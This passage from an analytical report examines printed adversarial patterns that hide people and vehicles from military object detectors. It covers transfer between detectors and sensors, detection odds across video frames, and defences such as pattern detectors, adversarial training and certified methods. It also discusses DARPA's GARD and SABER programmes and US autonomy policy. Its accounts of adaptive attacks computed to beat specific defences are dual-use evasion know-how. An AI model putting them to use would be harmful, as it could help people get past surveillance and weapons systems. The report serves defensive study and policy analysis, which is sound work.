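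Outdoor results are mostly worse, probably because light varies more and changes the colours the camera records. Xu's shirt lost 17 percentage points against YOLOv2 when the wearer went outside. Cheng's poster reached 57 per cent outdoors, compared with 80 per cent over all conditions. The thermal clothing lost only about 3 points, but it was tested in only a few outdoor sessions, which can't show how it would perform on a hot afternoon.

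Busy surroundings seem to matter less. Xu's shirt worked in 73 per cent of frames in an office full of people and objects, 65 per cent in a car park and 54 per cent at a crossroads.

### When the detector is unknown

An adversary usually has to compute the pattern on a stand-in detector, so transfer rates are more relevant to military use than the rates in the first table. Transfer rates are also much lower in most studies. The next table shows results for patterns that researchers added to images digitally. The measures differ between rows, so results are best compared within a row, between the detector used to compute the pattern and the others.

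| Test | Measure | Same detector | Other detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, YOLOv2 and Faster R-CNN | Frames in which the attack succeeds | 61–74% | 10–13% |
| Guesmi and colleagues, four YOLO versions | 100 minus mAP | 67–93% | 49–74% |
| Cheng and colleagues, poster pattern from YOLOv2 to five others | 100 minus average precision | 80% | 34–68% |
| Van Lier and colleagues, between sensors | Reduction in mAP | 75–97% | 2–42% |

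Patterns transfer best between detectors with similar designs. Guesmi's four detectors all belong to the YOLO family. Cheng's pattern lost little of its effect on YOLOv3 but much more on YOLOv5, Faster R-CNN and others. Cheng's team suggests that Faster R-CNN and its relatives resist better because they consider more candidate boxes, each of which is another chance to find the person. The detector used to compute a pattern may also matter, since the one Cheng's team computed against Faster R-CNN transferred quite well to the YOLO detectors.

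In the TNO tests, a pattern's effect depended heavily on the sensor. A pattern computed for daytime infrared lowered mAP by 39 per cent on night-time infrared and by 29 per cent in visible light. A pattern computed for visible light lowered it by only 7 and 2 per cent on the two infrared detectors. An adversary who guesses wrong about which sensor a drone uses would therefore lose most of the pattern's benefit.

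Printed patterns can also fool newer detectors, but the results vary widely. *AdvTiles* (2026) computed a clothing pattern against YOLOv8 and reports transfer rates of 76 per cent to YOLOv5, 63 per cent to the recent YOLOv26 and 97 per cent to FCOS, which has a different design. These figures seem to come from digital images, and the paper presents them as examples of good transfer, so other pairs of detectors probably did worse. It also tested two detectors based on transformers, networks that weigh every part of an image against the others, and reports that the patterns still worked on detectors they were not computed for.

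*VFACamou* (2026) printed its own patterns and tested them outdoors, but probably used digital images to compare several earlier ones. One of these earlier patterns, designed to fool Faster R-CNN, made FCOS miss people 62 per cent of the time but YOLOv9 only 5 per cent. A success rate can therefore mislead if the detector is not named.

Xu's team computed one pattern against both YOLOv2 and Faster R-CNN. It worked in 53 per cent of digital frames against YOLOv2 and 47 per cent against Faster R-CNN. Patterns aimed at a single detector did better against that detector, at 74 and 61 per cent, but far worse against the other, at 10 to 13 per cent.

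It is hard to find tests of printed clothing on open-vocabulary detectors, which look for whatever a user describes in words. These models learn from very large collections of captioned pictures, so their weaknesses may differ from those of detectors with a fixed list of classes.

### Why a rate per frame is not a rate per encounter

Nearly all these tests count frames. *VFACamou* gives the usual formula:

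attack success rate = 1 − (frames in which the detector finds the person / all frames)

A sentry or a drone has many frames in which to find someone, and one detection may be enough to raise an alarm. Suppose a pattern hides its wearer in 47 per cent of frames, like Xu's shirt outdoors, and the camera records ten frames. If each frame were an independent chance, the wearer would escape all ten only about once in 1,900 encounters:

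0.47¹⁰ ≈ 0.0005, or 0.05%

At the other extreme, the ten frames might be so alike, like those of the man under the hedge in the earlier example, that the detector fails in all of them or in none. The chance of escaping detection would then remain 47 per cent.

Real encounters lie between these extremes. The table shows the probability of never being detected if the ten frames count as ten, three or one independent chances to detect the person.

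| Success rate per frame | Ten chances | Three chances | One chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47% | 0.05% | 10% | 47% |
| 80% | 11% | 51% | 80% |
| 96% | 66% | 88% | 96% |

Even a 96 per cent evasion rate gives limited protection over a long walk. If a detector had 100 independent chances to spot the wearer, the wearer would escape all of them less than 2 per cent of the time. The number of independent chances depends on how much the view changes, which researchers could estimate from their videos but rarely report. The videos of the visible-thermal clothing lasted about 45 seconds each, and the researchers took one image pair per second. These images vary more than consecutive frames would, but they all show the same person in the same clothes.

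The wearer's chance of escaping also depends on how many detections the software needs before it raises an alarm. Developers may require several so that a single false detection doesn't distract the operator. If the software needs three detections in ten independent frames, the wearer of the 47 per cent shirt escapes about 4 per cent of the time, compared with 0.05 per cent if one detection is enough.

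A system that had to detect its target in every frame would have the opposite problem. It would succeed in all ten only 0.2 per cent of the time:

0.53¹⁰ ≈ 0.002

A tracker can bridge short gaps in detection, so the order of the misses matters. Suppose a detector misses a person in 50 of 100 frames, giving the attack a success rate of 50 per cent. If it misses every other frame, a tracker can follow the person throughout. If it misses the last 50, as the person comes close enough for the pattern to work, the tracker may lose the person. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (2026), a survey, therefore treats missed detections and tracking failures as separate aims of an attack.

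A more useful test would have many people approach a camera from beyond its detection range, some in patterned clothes and some in ordinary ones. The researchers would report how many people the system never detected and how close the others came before it detected them.

### What nobody has shown about fielded weapons

No public test has shown a printed pattern hiding a person from the recognition software of a weapon in service. The tests on people used public detectors, and in most of them the camera was a few metres away and the pattern had been computed for the detector being tested. The Jeep test had a realistic viewpoint but involved no people or military software. The TNO study, which used military vehicles at realistic distances, tested no printed patterns.

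No public test has shown that fielded weapons can resist such patterns, either. Armies and manufacturers may have tested this privately, and they would have good reason to keep the results secret. Outsiders don't know which detectors these weapons use, how many pixels of a person the detectors need, or how many detections the weapons require before acting. They therefore can't convert a rate from a T-shirt test into the chance that a soldier wearing the pattern would reach a guarded position undetected.

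## How well defences work

A developer can defend a detector by finding and covering the printed pattern, training the detector to work despite it, or giving the system more input than a single image. Many defences work well against existing patterns, but most do much worse when an opponent computes a new pattern to defeat them.

### Spotting the pattern

Computed patterns are usually garish, so software can learn to look for them. In *The Promises and Perils of Adversarial Camouflage*, Van Etten pasted ten patterns from two earlier papers onto satellite images and trained a detector to find them. The detector scored an F1 of 99.9 out of 100 on new images, but these contained the same ten patterns as the training images, so the result shows only that a detector can find patterns it was trained on.

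He ran a harder test in *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery* (2022). This time he computed 24 patterns to disguise buses, cars, trucks and vans in drone pictures, trained a pattern detector on ten of them and tested it on all 24. The vehicle detector had an average F1 of 55 on undisguised vehicles and 38 on disguised ones. The pattern detector averaged 68. The patterns were therefore, on average, 24 per cent more detectable than the objects they hid:

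68 / 55 = 1.24

This is a ratio between two scores, and the gap is only 13 points. The average also covers a wide range of results. Four of the 24 patterns were harder to find than a plain vehicle, and one of these scored 13 while cutting the vehicle score to 25, the lowest of all. Van Etten suggests that the pattern detector missed it because it was black and white, unlike the ten training patterns, although judging by their names, two of those may also have been grey. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2021), in *You Cannot Easily Catch Me*, had already designed small patches that blend into the surrounding texture to make them harder for such software to detect.

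An opponent who wants to avoid a pattern detector usually has to use patterns that are less effective at hiding things. In Van Etten's tests, larger and more opaque patterns hid vehicles better but were also easier to detect. He added all the patterns digitally, and many were partly transparent, so printed versions might be easier or harder to detect.

Finding the pattern may be as useful to a guard as finding the person, since a printed square moving across a field probably has someone behind it.

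### Removing the pattern from the image

Other defences find the suspicious area, black it out or smooth it, and run the detector on the cleaned image. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared nine defences of this general kind on 11 detectors, using 94 patterns they had computed with 13 published methods. Without a defence, average precision for people was 31. The best three defences, NutNet, PAD and NAPGuard, raised it to between 76 and 77, and the weakest raised it to 56.

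The three best defences work in different ways. NAPGuard learns from examples of patterns, as Van Etten's software does. NutNet learns what ordinary images look like and flags areas that don't fit, much as AutoDetect does when it checks for poisoned training data. PAD uses a large model that divides an image into objects and looks for areas that don't belong. PAD takes about 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for live video. On the computer used in the tests, NutNet takes less than a tenth of a second, but that is still too slow to check every frame at 25 frames a second, which allows only 0.04 seconds per frame.

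How accurately a defence located the pattern was a poor guide to whether the detector would then find the person. NAPGuard located patterns best, but fewer attacks succeeded against NutNet. The team also photographed 30 printed patterns at distances of up to 9 metres. PAD did worse than many other defences on these photographs because it tended to mistake people for patterns and black them out. The defences were least effective when the pattern was within about 30 degrees of facing the camera directly, with scores 30 to 50 points lower than at other angles.

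Patterns that look natural are harder to remove. NAPGuard raised average precision from 37 to 79 against one conspicuous pattern, but only from 71 to 74 against one natural-looking pattern. The smaller gain is less worrying because the natural-looking pattern had done much less harm to begin with.

These defences depend on training data just as detectors do. Against a pattern designed for a cloak, the defence SAC left average precision at only 4. Retraining SAC on a larger collection of patterns, which didn't include the cloak pattern, raised the score to 71. Another defence, AD-YOLO, gained only four points from the same retraining. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) notes that public collections of patterns are still limited and that several research groups have built their own, which makes it hard to compare results between papers.

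### When the opponent knows about the defence

A test with existing patterns can show only that a defence stops those patterns. An opponent who knows that the system includes a pattern detector can add its output to the total that the computing program minimises:

total = highest object score + γ × suspicion score of the pattern detector

The weight γ sets how heavily the program prioritises avoiding suspicion. The program then searches for a design that both hides the person and gets past the defence. Researchers call this an adaptive attack.

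Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, tested ten defences in this way, with full access to each. The table compares their results with Zheng's for the five defences in both studies. All figures are the Faster R-CNN detector's average precision for people. The two studies used different pictures and patterns, so small differences mean little.

| Defence | Existing patterns | Cardboard pattern computed against the defence | Clothing computed against the defence |
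|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 37 | 0.2 |
| LGS | 81 | 24 | 3.9 |
| NAPGuard | 86 | 47 | 2.2 |
| AD-YOLO | 73 | 39 | 0.5 |
| Jedi | 68 | 64 | 2.3 |
| SAC | 66 | 57 | 0.3 |

LGS smooths areas of an image where neighbouring pixels differ sharply. It had one of the best scores against existing patterns, but against an informed opponent it did worse than no defence at all. Zheng and colleagues explain that such an opponent can get round it by computing a smoother pattern.

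Jedi lost little performance against the cardboard pattern. It looks for areas with a lot of unpredictable detail, and Zheng and colleagues found that patterns without such detail were also worse at fooling the detector. An opponent can therefore evade Jedi only by weakening the attack. But all ten defences, including Jedi, failed against patterned clothing, and none kept average precision above 6.

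PAD and a defence called DIFFender also held up fairly well in Zheng's own adaptive tests. Zheng's team attributes this to PAD's complexity and DIFFender's partial randomness, which make it hard to calculate how each pixel affects the result. This may be a weak reason for confidence. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), whom the team cites, warned that this difficulty gives a false sense of security because attackers can often get round it.

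Full access is the worst case, and most opponents would know less. But a developer can't rely on opponents knowing less, since a captured drone could reveal both the detector and the defence. A score against existing patterns is therefore weak evidence of how long a defence would last once an opponent had studied it.

### Training on adversarial patterns

Developers can also put patterns into the training images and keep the correct labels, so that the detector learns to report a person who is holding one. This resembles retraining on a new paint scheme, except that the program keeps computing new patterns against the detector as it learns. It looks for the parameters θ that give the lowest average loss when every image contains the most harmful pattern δ allowed:

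minimise over θ: average of [ maximum over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here *x* is a training image, *y* its labels, *f* the detector and *L* the loss. The calculation takes a lot of computing power. *IPG* (2025) points out that computing a new patch at every step is impractical, because an image with several objects has so many places where a patch could go.

Li and colleagues found a method that needs less computation. Their program picks a random square on an object, splits it into 64 tiles and keeps the 32 that affect the loss most. It changes those tiles strongly and adds a faint pattern over the whole image. It also reuses calculations that training needs anyway, so the total computation stays close to that of normal training.

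The table shows average precision in detecting people when the opponent computes the pattern against the trained detector. The last column is for clothing designed to look like ordinary camouflage.

| Training | Cardboard pattern | Patterned clothing | Camouflage-like clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 37 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| With square patches | 35 | 2 | 1 |
| With patches and faint patterns | 73 | 25 | 20 |
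| Full method | 78 | 60 | 56 |

Training on square patches alone did not help here, even against another square. Adding the faint pattern brought the largest gain against the cardboard pattern, raising the score from 35 to 73. Against clothing, it helped less than the step added in the full method, which keeps only the tiles that affect the loss most. Strong patterns over a larger area made training worse, and the researchers suspect that too little of the person remained visible for the detector to learn from.

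The full method lowered the score on ordinary pictures by less than one point, from 96.2 to 95.4. It achieved the best published result in this comparison; the next-best method scored 31 against the patterned clothing. How well it works also depends on the detector. With one called FCOS, training raised the score against the cardboard pattern only from 54 to 58.

The clothing results come from a computer-generated person placed in photographs. The detector also found people wearing such clothes in most frames of four real videos. However, the videos came from the teams that had designed the clothes, and those teams could not have designed them to defeat the new detector.

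Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, studied what happens when attacker and defender keep adapting to each other. The team, mostly from the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, computed a pattern against YOLOv10, retrained the detector on it, then computed a new pattern against the retrained detector. They repeated this cycle for five rounds of retraining.

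Each retrained detector handled the first pattern better than the original detector did, but new patterns kept working. On a stricter version of average precision, the detector scored 59 on clean pictures and 52 when plain grey squares covered part of some people. When each round used only one new pattern, the patterns lowered the score by another 10 points on average and up to 16. Retraining on just the three latest patterns also made the detector worse at resisting the previous round's patterns, but keeping all the old patterns in the training set fixed this.

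The later patterns often worked better than the first ones against 21 other detectors that had no such training. An opponent who obtains a detector trained this way may therefore learn to make patterns that work better against other detectors. The researchers conclude that this kind of training only partly restores performance. They caution that other settings could give different results, and they tested few rounds because each pattern took three and a half hours to compute.

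### Guarantees for patches of limited size

Some defences come with a mathematical proof that no patch of a certain size can defeat them for a given object, however the opponent designs it. Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues (2022), in *ObjectSeeker*, proved this for a method that works as follows:

1. The program draws evenly spaced vertical and horizontal lines across the image.
2. For each line, it blacks out the image on one side and runs an ordinary detector on the other, then swaps sides.
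3. It merges the resulting boxes with those from the full image and removes duplicates, using a rule that a patch cannot exploit to delete a good box.

If a patch is small enough, at least one line misses it, which leaves a partial image with none of the patch in it. If the detector finds a person in that partial image, the final output will include that person. To measure how often this works, the researchers take a labelled picture and check every position the patch could occupy. An object counts as certified only if the method finds it for every position.

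The tests used everyday photographs of 80 classes of object, with patches that covered 1 per cent of the picture. The detector was set to find 60 per cent of objects in pictures without patches.

| Position of the patch | Objects certified |
|---|---|
| Far from the object | 41.5% |
| Near the object | 28.8% |
| On the object | 15.5% |

A patch that a person wears or carries belongs in the last row, where the guarantee covers about one object in six. Some of the other objects are impossible to protect, because a patch that takes up 1 per cent of a 640 by 480 pixel picture is a square 55 pixels wide, which can cover a small object completely. An opponent may still be unable to hide an object that has no guarantee. However, a box counts in these results even if it covers only a sliver of the object.

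The defence lowers average precision on ordinary pictures by about one point, but it is slow. With 30 lines, the detector has to run at least 60 extra times on every image. According to Zheng and colleagues, the computation needed rises exponentially with the number of patches.

An informed opponent would use a pattern that the proof doesn't cover, which would be easier than breaking the proof. A patterned shirt and trousers, for example, leave little more than the head visible once the program has blacked out the pattern.

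Defences without guarantees can still score higher in ordinary tests than defences with them. Zheng and colleagues put one existing patch on people and ran YOLOv3 with each defence. Average precision was 87 with NutNet, which has no guarantee, and 69 with ObjectSeeker, which has one. The patch wasn't designed to beat either defence, so the test didn't measure the benefit of ObjectSeeker's guarantee.

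More recently, researchers have also tried to guarantee a warning when a patch has changed the model's answer. This is easier than guaranteeing the right answer, but someone must still work out what is in the image. Older methods could not guarantee a warning for an image that the model already mislabels, or when partly masked copies of the image get different labels. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extended the guarantee to some of these cases.

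### Adding other sensors

A second sensor helps only if the system combines their results sensibly. Suppose a shirt hides its wearer from an ordinary camera in 60 per cent of frames and from a thermal camera in 20 per cent, and the misses are independent. The system could report a person when either camera detects one, or only when both do.

| Rule | Wearer missed | False alarms, if each camera gives 1% |
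|---|---|---|
| Either camera is enough | 0.6 × 0.2 = 12% | about 2% |
| Both must agree | 1 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 68% | 0.01% |

Under the second rule, adding a thermal camera makes the shirt more effective, because the shirt only has to fool one of the two cameras. Developers may still prefer that rule for a weapon that fires by itself, since false alarms could kill people.

Many combined detectors feed the visible and infrared images into one network, which learns how much to rely on each, instead of using a fixed rule. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* showed that an opponent can compute a pattern to evade that kind of network too, but the clothes have to work in visible light and infrared at once, which makes them harder to produce than a printed shirt.

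A printed pattern on clothing should do little to hide a person from radar, because it barely changes the echo from the body behind it. This is inferred from physics, since the clothing tests used only ordinary and thermal cameras. However, a person lying still returns only a weak echo, so an opponent wearing the pattern could evade both the camera and the radar by keeping still, but could not then get any closer.

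### Pooling evidence over time

Video gives a system more chances to find someone, and requiring several detections before an alarm removes many random errors. If an empty patch of ground causes a false detection in 1 per cent of frames, requiring at least three detections in ten independent frames reduces the chance of a false alarm to about 0.01 per cent.

The same rule usually detects someone wearing a moderately effective pattern, but a strong pattern that works in 80 per cent of frames lets its wearer escape detection about 68 per cent of the time.

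Real frames resemble one another, so the benefit is smaller in practice. Frames vary more when the camera moves, so a drone should gather more information by circling a suspicious spot than by hovering.

*Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (2025) describes a defence that seeks out new views and combines the information from them. The researchers tested it on vehicles with a patch on the side that filled a quarter of the box around the vehicle. They optimised the patches over many viewpoints at once, as an informed opponent would, and one attack targeted the internal features that the defence uses. A pattern that has to work from every side is usually weaker from any one of them, so this defence makes attacks harder even when it doesn't stop them.

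### Lowering the confidence threshold

A pattern only has to push a person's score below the confidence threshold to hide them from the detector. In the toy model, it lowered the score from 0.62 to 0.38, so the model would still have detected the person with a threshold of 0.3. Lowering the threshold requires no new software, but it produces more false alarms.

Suppose a detector examines 10,000 regions of an image and 20 of them contain people. The table compares two invented threshold settings.

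| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 95% |
| People found | 18 | 19 |
| Share of empty regions reported | 0.1% | 1% |
| False alarms | about 10 | about 100 |
| Total reports | about 28 | about 119 |
| Share of reports that are right | 64% | 16% |

The lower threshold finds one more person and adds 90 false alarms. Even a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent produces about 100 false alarms because it applies to 9,980 empty regions, while recall applies to only 20 people. If an operator spends five seconds on each report, checking them all takes about ten minutes instead of just over two.

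Requiring detections in several frames can remove some of the extra false alarms that a low threshold causes, so the two measures work better together. But a low threshold doesn't stop an opponent who knows about it, because the program that computes the pattern can keep running until the score falls below 0.3.

### Human review

People are rarely fooled by the patterns that fool detectors. Someone who looks at a clear picture of a person in a garish shirt will see a person. DARPA (2019) describes an altered stop sign that software classified as a 45 mph speed limit sign, although a human would have recognised it easily.

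That example involves a road sign seen from a car. Someone reviewing drone video may see a figure only ten pixels tall, where neither the pattern nor the person is obvious. An opponent can also choose clothing that looks natural, which is less effective against the software but gives the reviewer less reason to look closely.

A larger problem is that a reviewer who checks only the detector's reports finds nobody it missed. Checking other regions at random offers very little immediate help. In the example with the higher threshold, two people remain among 9,972 unreported regions, so a reviewer who checks 100 of those regions at random has about a 2 per cent chance of finding at least one of the two people. Over many days, however, developers could use such checks to estimate how many people the detector misses.

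A pattern detector can help human reviewers by flagging places where something may be hidden. An opponent who knew this could scatter printed patterns to waste the reviewers' time.

### GARD and SABER

DARPA's Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) programme, announced in 2019, is the best-known official work on these defences. According to DARPA's *GARD*, defences tended to work only against particular attacks, and the usual tests relied on simple measures that might have little to do with security. The programme aimed to develop defences against broad categories of attack and test them in realistic scenarios.

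Its researchers came from IBM, MITRE, Google Research, Two Six Technologies and the University of Chicago. They published four main resources:

- Armory, a testing platform. DARPA (2021) says that researchers can use it to run a defence against known attacks and then change the scenario to see whether the results hold.
- The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library for carrying out attacks and building defences. It also covers data poisoning.
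- APRICOT, a collection of photographs of printed patches in real places. It has 1,011 images of 60 patches, so Zheng's collection, with 94,000 images, is far larger, but those patches are digital.
- A set of deliberately simple defences from Google Research, which DARPA calls "test dummies". Researchers can practise on them.

The manager of GARD told ExecutiveGov (2021) that the aim was to help researchers understand how their ideas really work and avoid common mistakes that weaken a defence. *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (DefenseScoop, March 2024) reported that DARPA had handed GARD's defences to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. The transfer shows official interest, but not which weapons, if any, use the defences.

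DARPA's newer programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), tests whole systems instead of developing defences. It is building a red team, a group that attacks its own side's systems to find their weaknesses. According to DARPA's *SABER*, the team will work on autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft that could enter service within one to three years. The agency says researchers have usually tested attacks under much more controlled conditions than those on a battlefield.

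SABER's rules reflect several problems with existing tests. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) says that the red team will get different amounts of information about the system, so testers can see how much an opponent's knowledge matters. The team must also consider several sensors at once. The ground vehicle has ordinary cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and the drone has ordinary and thermal cameras. The red team will include specialists in both hacking and physical deception.

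According to DARPA, SABER's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, says no well-developed capability exists to assess AI systems already in use for such weaknesses. He is particularly concerned that an adversary could combine different kinds of attack. Military Aerospace's *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (February 2026) reported that the defence company BAE Systems had won a $3.9 million contract to develop techniques and tools for the programme. DARPA's public pages on SABER describe its aims and rules but give no test results.

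## Does the evidence show a serious military risk?

A detector that a printed shirt can fool in a test is a serious military risk only if several other things are also true. The argument that it is one has five premises:

1. The system acts only on what its detector reports.
2. The detector misses some people or objects in its sensor's view.
3. An opponent can cause such misses at a bearable cost.
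4. The misses continue despite technical defences and human review.
5. The consequences are grave.

All five have to be true of the same system, but the evidence for them comes from different ones. The drones that search by themselves are in Ukraine, the highest evasion rates come from public detectors a few metres from a volunteer, and most of the military accuracy figures come from Maven. If each premise had an 80 per cent chance of being true of a given weapon, and the chances were independent, all five would be true only about one time in three:

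0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

### Which systems depend on a detector

A sceptic can object that few weapons fit the first premise. Many munitions fly to coordinates, and human operators still fly most combat drones. *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, cites an estimate that drones account for about 70 per cent of Russian casualties, but the estimate doesn't show how many of those soldiers were found by software.

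The objection may weaken with time. Ukraine aims to make 10 million drones this year, and the Economist article in Infobae predicts that AI will take on more of the work as their number grows. On 30 September, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to build and supply autonomous systems for the whole US military. But these plans don't show that any particular weapon relies on its detector. The best evidence of such reliance is for drones that hunt vehicles, such as the Hornet. When the targets are people, guard systems that wait for an alert do rely on detection, and so does any count of civilians that an analyst takes straight from the software. Reports of drones that search for people remain unconfirmed.

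Hardly anyone disputes that detectors miss people and vehicles. The better objection to the second premise is that soldiers miss them too. In Texas Public Radio's *The secret campaign within the Pentagon to bring AI into combat*, Katrina Manson says Maven sometimes spotted US Marines during a battle quickly enough for their own side to count them as safe before calling in a missile. If soldiers working alone would have missed more of the Marines, the software made those strikes safer.

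This comparison works for accidental misses, but not when attackers deliberately exploit the detector's weaknesses. Suppose 10 per cent of people crawl, and a detector misses all of them but no one else, while a guard misses 20 per cent of people whatever their posture. The detector is better on average. But once attackers discover the weakness and all crawl, the detector misses every one of them, while the guard still misses only 20 per cent.

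### Computed patterns against cheaper deception

A patterned shirt is cheap to print, but its maker needs the enemy's detector or a good substitute, has to know which sensor the detector uses, and can't easily tell when the enemy has retrained it. A commander could reasonably prefer a method that doesn't require this knowledge.

| Means | Sensors affected | Would it also deceive a human viewer? | What the user must know | Main drawback |
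|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke | Ordinary cameras, and some types block thermal ones | Yes | Wind and timing | Drifts away, and shows that something is happening |
| Net or foliage | Ordinary cameras, and some nets also reduce heat | Often | What the background looks like | Awkward to move with |
| Decoy | Whichever it imitates | Often, from a distance | What the real object looks like to the sensor | Doesn't hide the real object |
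| Unusual paint | Mainly ordinary cameras | No | Roughly what the training images showed | May stop working after retraining |
| Computed pattern | The one it was computed for | No | The detector, or a similar one | Needs enough pixels and a suitable angle |

The evidence is clearest for decoys, though neither Russia nor Ukraine had to find a weakness in a neural network to use or counter them. Maurin describes how Russia sends foam and wooden drones alongside its armed ones, each decoy fitted with a lens that makes it look like an armed drone on radar. A decoy costs less than $10,000, while a Western surface-to-air interceptor costs from several hundred thousand dollars to several million. If a decoy draws a $500,000 missile, the defender spends at least 50 times as much as the attacker. Ukraine responded with an interceptor drone that costs $2,500.

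Deception can also cost nothing. Maurin, who served at a Ukrainian command post near Pokrovsk, made a fake radio call in January 2025, pretending to be in a trench that the Russians might already have taken. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers and an unarmed third person coming out of a bunker to check the trench, which revealed who held the position. The US Army also seems to be considering more than clothing and paint. Trevithick (2026) reports in *Drones Are Creating New Opportunities For The U.S. Army* that deception is becoming a primary task for uncrewed platforms in the Army's new concept of operations.

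So an opponent can probably cause misses affordably, at least with a camouflage net. But a net can also hide a tank from a human observer, so replacing the software with soldiers would leave much of the problem in place. The risk specific to AI is limited to disguises that a person would see through, such as the Marines' cardboard box, the striped trucks and the shirt with a computed pattern.

A computed pattern would be most useful to someone who has to approach a fixed camera whose detector they know and whose video nobody is watching, because smoke could raise the alarm and a net would slow them down. But they would first have to cross ground where the camera can recognise a person but can't record the pattern clearly. Adversaries could therefore plausibly use computed patterns to avoid being recognised as people only in narrow conditions. For vehicles, printed patterns failed in the most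 realistic test, so paint and nets are probably better choices.

### Whether defences and reviewers catch the misses

Developers can remove a disguise's advantage by retraining the system once they know about it. A second sensor may also detect what the first one misses, and an operator can check the screen. Together, these measures might leave an opponent with very little to exploit.

There is strong laboratory evidence that defences can fail when the target is a person. Li's team tested ten defences, and clothing with patterns computed to beat them defeated all ten, though only with full access to each defence. The team's own training method did much better. For vehicles, the evidence concerns ordinary camouflage more than computed patterns, and retraining removed only part of the problem. Defences therefore offer only partial protection for both people and vehicles, and the worst cases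 depend on what the opponent knows.

Human review also needs time. RUSI warns that when people and machines work at different speeds, the technology may drive human decisions instead of supporting them, even with strict safeguards.

The figure behind much of this worry is the claim that US forces struck over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war. If 20 teams had shared 1,000 targets equally and worked round the clock, each would have had about 29 minutes per target:

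20 × 24 × 60 / 1,000 = 28.8

The number of strikes alone therefore doesn't show that reviewers were rushed, or how much of their review time, if any, they spent looking for people the software had missed.

### Who gains and who is harmed

If a weapon attacks every person it detects, failing to detect someone can be harmless or even save their life. This is a good objection to the claim that missed detections have grave consequences, but it applies only to weapons that target people, not to software used to guard a base or count civilians before a strike.

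Failing to recognise a supply truck is mostly a lost opportunity, but an unrecognised tank may kill the soldiers it is approaching. The most serious cases for civilians involve people or the vehicles carrying them.

Soldiers are in a much better position than civilians to exploit a detector's failure to recognise people. An army can test a design for evading detection on a captured drone, issue it to thousands of troops and replace it when it stops working. Civilians near the front have no way to find out which detector a drone overhead is using.

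Fighters' disguises can shift the danger onto civilians even if the weapon's software doesn't change. Suppose 50 fighters and 50 civilians are in an area, and a weapon that cannot tell them apart detects 80 per cent of each group. The fighters then adopt a pattern that lowers their detection rate to 30 per cent. The weapon's owners respond by making the detector more sensitive, which raises the rates to 50 per cent for fighters and 90 per cent for civilians.

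| Situation | Fighters detected | Civilians detected | Civilian share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pattern | 40 | 40 | 50% |
| Fighters wear the pattern | 15 | 40 | 73% |
| Detector loosened | 25 | 45 | 64% |

Lowering the detector's threshold exposes five more civilians to attack. It also produces more false alarms, and a weapon that fires at a false alarm can kill a bystander it never detected. The danger comes from changing the threshold to detect people in disguise without checking how this affects everyone else.

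Non-state groups may also face this choice. The UN human rights office warned that armed groups and criminal organisations could increasingly get hold of autonomous weapons that target people unless states prohibit such weapons, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). These groups would probably have less capacity and less reason than states to test a detector.

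### The case for better data and testing

Defence ministries and developers generally treat these failures as an engineering problem, to be solved by collecting better data, testing the weapon against realistic opponents and correcting the faults they find. They can accept that detectors miss things and that opponents exploit this, but they must reject the fourth premise, because they assume that testing and repair can reduce the misses to an acceptable level.

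The clearest official statement of this is Directive 3000.09, the US policy on autonomy in weapons. The version in force since January 2023, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), requires realistic testing that gives "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The 2012 version mentioned adaptive adversaries but not their countermeasures. It also said that testing would "ensure" that weapons worked as expected, and Scharre (2023) calls the new wording a softer requirement. The new wording is arguably also more accurate, since no test can cover every disguise.

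Several other provisions bear directly on target recognition:

- Weapons that use AI must be designed to resist adversarial attacks and spoofing.
- The services must arrange monitoring to identify changes in the weapon or its surroundings that call for more testing.
- Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. They must do so again if the expected countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them.
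- Some weapons don't need this senior review, including supervised ones that defend bases, ships or vehicles against certain attacks. These exemptions for autonomous weapons cover only equipment as a target, so one that attacks people can't use them.

The directive doesn't apply to unarmed platforms or to systems that aren't weapons. It therefore doesn't seem to cover software that counts civilians in video from an unarmed drone, even if an officer relies on the count when approving a strike. The directive also leaves open what counts as a "practicable" countermeasure. A cardboard box would qualify, but testers would have to think of it before they could test against it.

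The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, issued in June 2026, ordered an update to the 2023 text within 90 days and a review every year after that. No new version had appeared by the end of September, according to a Washington Post report relayed by the Russian-language outlet RTVI, and the 2023 text appears to be the latest public one. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

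Outsiders can't easily check whether the Pentagon follows the directive, because officials have repeatedly declined to say which weapons they have reviewed (DefenseScoop, 2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) asked for transparent reviews and limits on waivers.

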